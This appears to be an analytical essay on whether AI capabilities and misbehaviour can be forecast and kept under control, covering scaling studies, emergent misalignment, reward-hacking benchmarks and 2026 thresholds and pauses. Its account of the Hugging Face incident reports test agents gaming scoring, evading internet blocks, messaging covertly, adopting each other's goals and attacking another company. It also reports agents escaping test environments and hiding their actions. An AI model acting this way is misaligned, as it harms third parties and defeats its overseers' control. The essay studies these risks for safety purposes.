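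The people who built the tests also expected models to gain the abilities being tested, though they didn't have to predict when. AISI designed a 32-step attack before any model could finish one, and Epoch AI wrote Tier 4 when the best model could solve about 5% of it.

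## Why capability is easier to forecast than behaviour

AISI and Epoch AI could write tests for abilities that no model yet had because they knew what success would look like. Unwanted behaviour is harder to anticipate, since a developer may not know what to look for or where it will appear. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) described this contrast early. Amodei co-wrote this Anthropic paper, so the idea that AI is predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another isn't new to him.

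"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" says that developers can predict a larger model's loss on a broad range of text, but not its specific capabilities, the inputs people will give it or the outputs it will produce. It compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day. Its example of an unforeseen input is from AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players worked out how to make it discuss any topic they liked. The makers had released all of GPT-3's abilities while thinking of only one use, and a forecast of its loss would not have warned them. Ganguli and colleagues thought this mix of predictability and unpredictability was risky because predictable gains attract investment and speed up development, while unpredictable capabilities, inputs and outputs make the consequences hard to anticipate.

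Propensity, what a system tends to do, is a rate over many outputs, so it should be easier to predict than a single output, much as a season is easier to predict than a day's weather. In practice it has been harder to predict than loss, probably for two reasons. First, training lowers loss directly, while a tendency to flatter users or cheat on tests is usually an unintended side effect. Second, developers measure loss on text similar to the training text, while these tendencies matter most in situations that training didn't cover.

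### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A capable system's goal can be predictable even when its individual actions are not. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, knew that it would try to win, but they could not predict each of its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves, so to build a program better than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves.

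Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that as a chess program gets stronger, we become more confident that it will win and less sure of its next move. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind much greater than his own.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference by comparing the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every legal move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas the same move from Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed.

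All of this depends on knowing that Deep Blue plays to win. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games when it tries to win and 1% when it tries to lose, and you are 90% sure that it is trying to win. Your estimate of its chance of winning would be about 89%. If the program became perfect at both, your estimate would rise only to 90%. The remaining doubt is about the program's goal, which you can't learn by measuring its strength. A forecast of an AI system's capabilities has the same limitation, because it shows how effectively the system could pursue a goal but not which goal it will pursue.

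We can sometimes predict a system's methods without knowing its goal, because many goals require the same things. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine that efficiently collects and distributes energy, which we could recognise as designed without knowing its purpose. Similarly, a capable agent might seek access to more computers whatever its task. Moves are also predictable in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where everyone can work out the best move.

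### Whether larger models fail more consistently

The chess argument assumes a player that consistently pursues a goal, and language models may not be like that. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things at random. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

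error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, while a larger model has an error of 5, with 1.5 from bias and 3.5 from variance. The larger model is more accurate, but its incoherence is 70%, compared with 40% for the small model.

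The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among answers to the same question, those with longer-than-usual reasoning were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The pattern therefore isn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

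As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the
 latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believed the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. This is a large exception, because rewards in real training are often flawed.

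If a model misbehaves at random, its developer may be able to forecast how often it will do so, even without being able to predict each instance. Similarly, we can predict the share of sixes in a million rolls of a die but not the result of any single roll.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Rare misbehaviour is hard to forecast because a test covers far fewer queries than a deployment. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 queries on average, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a million queries from users are almost certain to include at least one case.

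Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of rare behaviours from a small test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model will produce the behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. Even a query that the model almost always refuses may have a *p* slightly above zero. They then look at the queries with the highest *p*, because those cause much of the danger.

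The largest *p* rises in a regular way as the number of queries, *n*, grows. If Q(*n*) is the level that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

−log Q(*n*) = c × *n*<sup>−k</sup>

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of about one in 32,000. With logarithms to base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4.5, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives the forecast:

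| Number of queries | −log Q | Chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.9 | 1 in 79 |

A small error in the factor greatly changes the estimated chance. If the factor were 0.8 from 1,000 queries onwards, the chance at 100,000 queries would be 1 in 760, and if it were 0.7, the chance would be 1 in 160.

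In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast whether Claude models would reveal information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve was too low 72% of the time, so it would give false reassurance more often.

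They also wrote 100,000 instructions giving a model a role, such as assisting with sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

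This is good evidence that some behaviour can be forecast, but it covers the easier part of the problem, where the model stays the same and only the number of queries grows. The method also requires somebody to name the behaviour beforehand, and it assumes that users will ask the same sorts of things as the testers, whereas people trying to misuse a model will change their approach until something works.

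A safety team also can't tell from a probability what the behaviour will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviours before release. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

A model's tendencies can change with further training, sometimes in ways that seem unrelated to that training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on data with a narrow flaw makes it behave badly on many other subjects. "Emergent" means something different here than in "emergent ability", since the change comes from a small amount of further training and doesn't require a larger model.

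*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) indicates how large the effect can be. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a model, each on narrow data about one subject: medicine, finance or sport. They then gave each version 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. The medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance version 34.5% and the sports version 27.3%.

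Training data that isn't malicious can also make a model give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences or on a liking for toilet humour. On eight open-ended prompts, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.5% after the toilet humour training. These rates are similar to the 4% that another group found after training a model on deliberately bad code. A developer who removed all malicious data might therefore still get misaligned answers.

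The percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the prompts, the AI model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a model can look misaligned when it has only become less capable, and that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. It recommends measuring eight behaviours separately. Loss is easier to compare because everyone computes it with the same formula. Until researchers agree on what to measure as misalignment, it will be hard to tell whether a forecast of it came true.

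### Looking for scaling laws of behaviour

Some behaviours change with model size, but not all in the same direction. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, collects the published trends. Larger models flatter users more, but their confidence matches their accuracy better. Results conflict for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One study found that resistance to jailbreaks didn't depend on size within families of models. Another found that a jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples needed fewer examples to work on larger models. A third found that models trained on human ratings became harder to attack as they grew. Trends can differ even within one family of models. Between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, the rate at which some Qwen models went along with a user's false claims about an image rose from 72% to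 95%, while the rate at which they answered from the wording alone fell from 28% to 5%.

Canale proposes measuring the effort needed to reduce each bad behaviour to a fixed level, and assumes this effort grows as N<sup>α</sup>, where N is the model's size. For a set of small models under adversarial attack, he found an α of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needs about four times the effort. In a trial on Qwen models, α was close to zero for correcting false answers and 0.89 for flattery, though the flattery result was too uncertain to classify. He doesn't claim these figures apply to frontier models.

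His framework also gives a reason to distrust forecasts from small models. Suppose 99% of the effort on a small model goes to problems with α = 0.5 and 1% to a problem with α = 1.2. On a model 1,000 times larger, the α = 1.2 problem takes 56% of the effort. A developer who measured only small models would estimate an overall α of 0.51, but the overall α at the larger size would be 0.89. The developer would therefore underestimate the effort needed for safety, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

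Studies of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, mostly find that larger models do it less but don't stop. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that tested the features in combination. Almost all of the agents passed the visible tests. The gap between scores on the two sets, which the researchers treat as a measure of reward hacking, was smaller for more capable models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line program that had memorised the test inputs.

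The gap grew with the length of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't predict the gap on a particular task well. The measure also doesn't separate honest failure from cheating, since an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails has the same gap as one that never tried. Because developers give better models longer tasks, reward hacking could become more common even if each new model does less of it on the same task.

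*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger size and a better reward both reduced reward hacking in models that answer questions about images. With the better reward, the largest model (32 billion parameters) still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that, across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the ability to recognise tests grows predictably with size. It left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

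A later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), included Qwen and found no such law. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its input is a test. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and one that separates tests from other inputs perfectly scores 1. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 as models grew to 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59 as models grew. The smooth trend seems to depend on which families researchers include. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so none of these scores measures how often a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

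### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. It had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do, but had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, examined what the agents did.

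Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had not set out to attack anyone. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to get the answers by other means or to make the scoring system accept a false solution.

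Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the main causes OpenAI identified: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Researchers had predicted the first of these in general terms, and had plenty of evidence for it. In May, METR had published a list of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Someone who knew that the agents were very capable and were trying to get a high score could have predicted that they would attack the scoring system. But OpenAI could not have inferred from this that the attack would reach another company's computers, just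 as someone who expects Deep Blue to win can't infer its moves. The agents' possible actions were also less constrained than chess moves, which are limited by fixed rules and the edges of the board.

OpenAI also had more specific warnings. Its staff noticed in May that agents were leaving messages and getting onto the internet. The company blocked that access, but agents found other ways to get online. Their traffic caused an outage in early July, but the managers who dealt with it didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Part of the problem was therefore that OpenAI failed to act on evidence it already had, and a better theory of AI behaviour would not have fixed that.

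The main surprise seems to have been that the agents cooperated. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", in a report quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents divided up the work and assigned tasks to each other. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work traceable to it.

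Tests of single agents would probably not have revealed this. Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. A large group can therefore behave worse than its typical member. If 1,200 agents acted independently and each had a 0.1% chance of starting something harmful, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did so. But these agents read each other's messages, so they were not independent, and hundreds could take up one agent's idea.

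The record of the incident is incomplete. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. METR also used AI models to analyse the agents' records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the models were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. The agents' reasons for acting are therefore less certain than their actions.

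The attack is also relevant to the claim that advanced AI will mostly fail at random. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards an aim that nobody had given them, which looks much more like a consistent error than noise. The attack fits the exception Hägele and colleagues made for badly specified rewards. Sharing results may also have helped the agents correct each other's mistakes, much as averaging several answers reduces variance, but this is speculation.

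### Whether better theory could make behaviour forecastable

The way the agents were trained explains much of this behaviour. Developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as passing a test, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats reward hacking as a natural consequence of training this way. Christiano similarly argues in his Hinton Lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

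If bad behaviour follows from incentives, a good enough theory should be able to predict it. Research on behaviour may be at an earlier stage than research on loss, which was also once hard to predict. Ganguli and colleagues describe how scaling laws turned the development of large models from trial and error into something closer to engineering.

The best evidence for this hope comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote over 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular failure, such as deception or flattery. To make the test realistic, they scored forecasts for the five most capable models that were based only on results from weaker models and other datasets.

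Leading AI models did little better than guessing when simply asked for a forecast, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on the same kind of scale as the probes, where 0.5 is chance. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. In another method, an AI read the training data and rated how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula scored 0.80 by combining these ratings with how common the failure was in earlier experiments and how the model had behaved before training.

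That is a real improvement, though still far from the accuracy of a loss forecast. About 22% of the test cases turned out badly, so answering 22% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.172. The method's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower. The dataset mattered more than either the model or the type of failure, which supports the idea that behaviour follows from training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could be used to predict which prompts it would answer badly afterwards.

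However, Chen and colleagues studied training on example answers, not reinforcement learning, where reward hacking arises. They measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. Removing the examples their method flagged from a real training set usually improved the resulting models' performance on those questions, but gave them little advantage in an audit of open-ended conversations.

An explanation can also make sense afterwards without having predicted anything, just as a curve can fit results that nobody predicted. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. An incentive theory can explain either outcome, so it is useful for forecasting only if it predicts which one will happen. To forecast the Hugging Face attack, it would also have had to predict that agents would take on each other's goals, which their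 individual rewards don't obviously explain.

Testing such a theory requires information that outsiders rarely have. After the attack, METR asked AI companies to let independent researchers run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, so they could trace the behaviour to particular parts of the training.

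## Whether a forecastable technology can be kept under control

An investigation can explain an attack afterwards, but a safety team would rather be ready before it happens. Forecasts might make that possible. The hope that a forecastable technology is also a controllable one depends on four premises:

1. Developers can forecast dangerous capabilities.
2. People can work out from a forecast what they need to prepare.
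3. They can finish preparing before the capability arrives.
4. Those who are able to act will act.

If all four premises are true, people can keep AI under control. But if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. Even if one is false, people might keep control some other way, such as by reacting quickly to problems nobody foresaw.

### Eclipses, thermostats and the first reactor

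Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse decades ahead to well within a minute, but nobody can stop one. The forecast is still useful because it lets people control how the eclipse affects them. They can protect their eyes, and grid operators can arrange other power for the hours when solar panels produce less.

A thermostat, by contrast, keeps a house at 20°C without forecasting the weather, by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. This works as long as the sensor is accurate, the boiler is powerful enough for the coldest night, and the house cools more slowly than the boiler can warm it.

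Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, was predictable and controllable for separate reasons. Enrico Fermi's team built it from graphite and uranium in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Fermi measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. When the team started the reactor that December, each generation of splitting atoms was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, so the reaction took about 1,160 generations to double.

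Most neutrons cause the next split within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, the reaction in Fermi's reactor would have doubled roughly every second, too fast for people moving control rods by hand. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, after an average of 13 seconds. They raise the average length of a generation to about 0.085 seconds and the doubling time to about a minute and a half. Without the delayed neutrons, Fermi could have calculated the growth just as well, but he could not have controlled it. If the team had let each generation grow by more than about 0.65%, the other neutrons would have sustained the growth by themselves, and the delayed ones would no longer have kept it slow enough to control.

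AI research is slowed by steps such as training runs, tests and human review. AI assistance may shorten these delays. A trend could therefore stay easy to extrapolate while people lose the time they need to respond to it.

### A forecast or a plan

Some trends are predictable because people work to keep them going. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. Moore's law came true partly because chip companies later drew up shared roadmaps of what each supplier had to deliver, and when, to keep pace with it.

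The growth of AI compute looks similar. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models, and models improve partly because developers have more data centres. If investors lost confidence, the trend could break without any change in the science. People can also choose to depart from the trend, whereas nobody can change the timing of an eclipse. Anthropic, for example, postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

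A trend in AI can be predictable without being a plan that someone can change. No single company set the trend. Each one expects its rivals to keep spending, so each has a reason to keep spending too. An outsider can then predict total spending quite well, because no company wants to be the one that slows down. In that case, the trend is predictable because the companies have little freedom to change course, and so little control over it.

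### Thresholds as early warnings

Companies and governments try to act on forecasts by setting thresholds at which extra precautions become due. The European Union's threshold is the one whose crossing is easiest to forecast. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers know before they start a training run whether it will exceed the threshold. Training Chinchilla took about a seventeenth of the threshold amount.

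But crossing this threshold reveals little about what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 2.8-fold a year, as it did from 2012 to 2023 by one estimate, a model that would have needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, needs only about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model well below the threshold. The threshold is still a reasonable and easy way to decide whose models need closer examination, and the European Commission can change the number, but any forecast of dangerous abilities has to come from the tests that follow.

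OpenAI sets its thresholds by what a model can do. For hacking, a model is roughly "High" when it removes the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated a model as High for the first time on 5 February, as a precaution. Less than seven months later, on 1 September, the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

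In early August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which gave the public 25 days' notice of the classification. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The threshold therefore led to action, but a safeguard that took eight months to build would have been late if work on it had begun only when a model reached High.

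*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research, which is for the company to make as much progress in one year as it would make in two at its baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it expects such a doubling but has not yet observed it.

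Anthropic's evidence about automated research was already weak in February 2026. Models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If one in ten employees disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests, and considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

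The next report came closer to the early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators suggested a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that they had not.

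No available measurement could distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of 2. On an index with a baseline of 15 points a year, those factors mean 29.6 and 30 points a year, while METR's range for the speed-up by October ran from 1.3 to 3. Even a precise numerical threshold gives an imprecise warning when the quantity is this hard to measure.

On 26 October, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. If the July models had already met the threshold, the announcement came almost four months late.

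The policy sensibly lets Anthropic act on expectations rather than wait for benchmark scores, which arrive after the research behind them. But Anthropic had METR leave out forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or when they will arrive. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the company would have made the same announcement with a more cautious forecast. The record suggests that developers can roughly forecast some dangerous capabilities, but may not recognise that a model has crossed a threshold until months later.

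### Preparing without knowing the details

Even if a safety team correctly forecasts that a capability index will rise 15 points in a year, it doesn't know which new dangers will come with the increase. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved cooperation between agents, which tests of single agents would probably have missed.

But many precautions don't require such detail. Architects include fire doors without knowing which room will burn. According to Zinner, Anthropic's plan for faster research includes what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from its staff and AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave extensive logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable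 with human employees.

A developer can foresee a danger and still fail to guard against it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had foreseen the danger and chosen a safeguard, but did not notice that the safeguard was incomplete.

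Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so it would be hard to learn how to control powerful AI while preventing it from existing. Amodei accepts something like this about past models. In his September essay, he compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn how to build AI well from today's models, because these can deceive, cheat and attack computers.

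If he is right, years of warning might be worth less than they seem. Preparation is most useful when models already resemble the dangerous ones but are still weak enough to study safely. A team that starts years ahead has only poor examples to study, and it may have just months left once good ones exist. This makes the second and third premises hard to satisfy at once.

### Nine months of work before a moving deadline

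Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a level 15 points above today's best model on an index that rises 15 points a year. The threshold is then 12 months away, and a safeguard that takes nine months will be ready three months early. If progress speeds up, the threshold comes closer:

| Speed-up | Points a year | Months to the threshold | Nine-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 12 | 3 months early |
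| 1.3 | 19.5 | 9.2 | about a week early |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 8.0 | 1 month late |
| 1.9 | 28.5 | 6.3 | 2.7 months late |
| 2.8 | 42 | 4.3 | 4.7 months late |
| 3 | 45 | 4.0 | 5 months late |

The safeguard is late if the speed-up is 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, or anywhere in the confidence interval around it. It is on time only if the speed-up is less than 1.33, which is close to the bottom of METR's wider range. The example is optimistic in treating the threshold as a known point on the index, because nobody knows how many points separate today's models from most of the abilities that worry people.

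A team also needs time to notice the speed-up. If it learns after three months that the rate is 1.9 times what it assumed, it has about 3.3 months to do the remaining six months of work. It would have to work 1.8 times as fast from then on, compared with 1.4 times as fast if it had known at the start.

AI might provide that help, because it can also speed up safety research. In one encouraging example, Anthropic set itself the goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on 6 October with an automated system, after about 230 days instead of 316. That is 1.4 times as fast as planned, roughly the speed-up the nine-month safeguard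 would need. But target dates often include slack, Anthropic initially had only moderate confidence in the plan, and this was a single goal with a clear measure of success.

Other safety work may be harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues argue that safety is more difficult to measure than capability, partly because AI systems might hide misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether a model has become safer. They also expect human institutions to adapt more slowly than AI can advance. A parliament, for example, can't speed up lawmaking the way a company can speed up testing.

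A developer can also gain time by slowing the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would lengthen each generation of models, somewhat like delayed neutrons in a reactor, and give people time to respond. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the restriction doesn't cover security and alignment research. Safety researchers can therefore still study the new model, which answers part of Hanson's objection.

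How much time would this buy? Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delay to two milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait for every improved model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every improved model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

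These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the one for the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027. In the nine-month example, the safeguard is 2.7 months late at METR's central estimate. A legal waiting period might close most or all of that gap, but the 14-day wait would close only about a sixth to a third of it.

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the later run with better methods. A company can therefore visibly delay one project without giving safety teams much more time.

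The statistician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond anyone's control, and that all progress would stop during a 14-day wait for each one. The six waits would then gain 84 days. He considers this absurdly little, and compares Amodei to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The value of slowing down depends on what people do with the time, but two-week waits could achieve little even under these generous assumptions.

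### Whether developers slow down

Developers did slow down several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused training that involved tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

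These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice. But they all came after something had gone wrong, whereas the fourth premise requires people to act on a forecast. Anthropic's postponement of pre-training is better evidence that people can do this. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that the postponement did not follow any incident. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and it is moving over 100 more employees to safety work. According to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in the statement quoted by Chan and Huamani, the company had also begun METR's review in anticipation of faster progress.

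Such delays are short because waiting lets competitors catch up. Amodei regards six weeks as substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. For the same reason, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The article is critical of the company but accepts his logic, and describes this as more worrying than bad faith would have been.

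Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run, so a company can slow down without having committed to it. A written threshold doesn't guarantee a slowdown, however. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading company to change its threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, companies' conduct depends on how dangerous a model seems at the time, which makes thresholds less useful as advance commitments.

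Outsiders also need to verify what the company does. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to what employees have. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators' work but writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Governments and the case against pausing

If competition stops companies from slowing down on their own, a government could require all of them to slow down. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, and Amodei, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The petition called for the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*.

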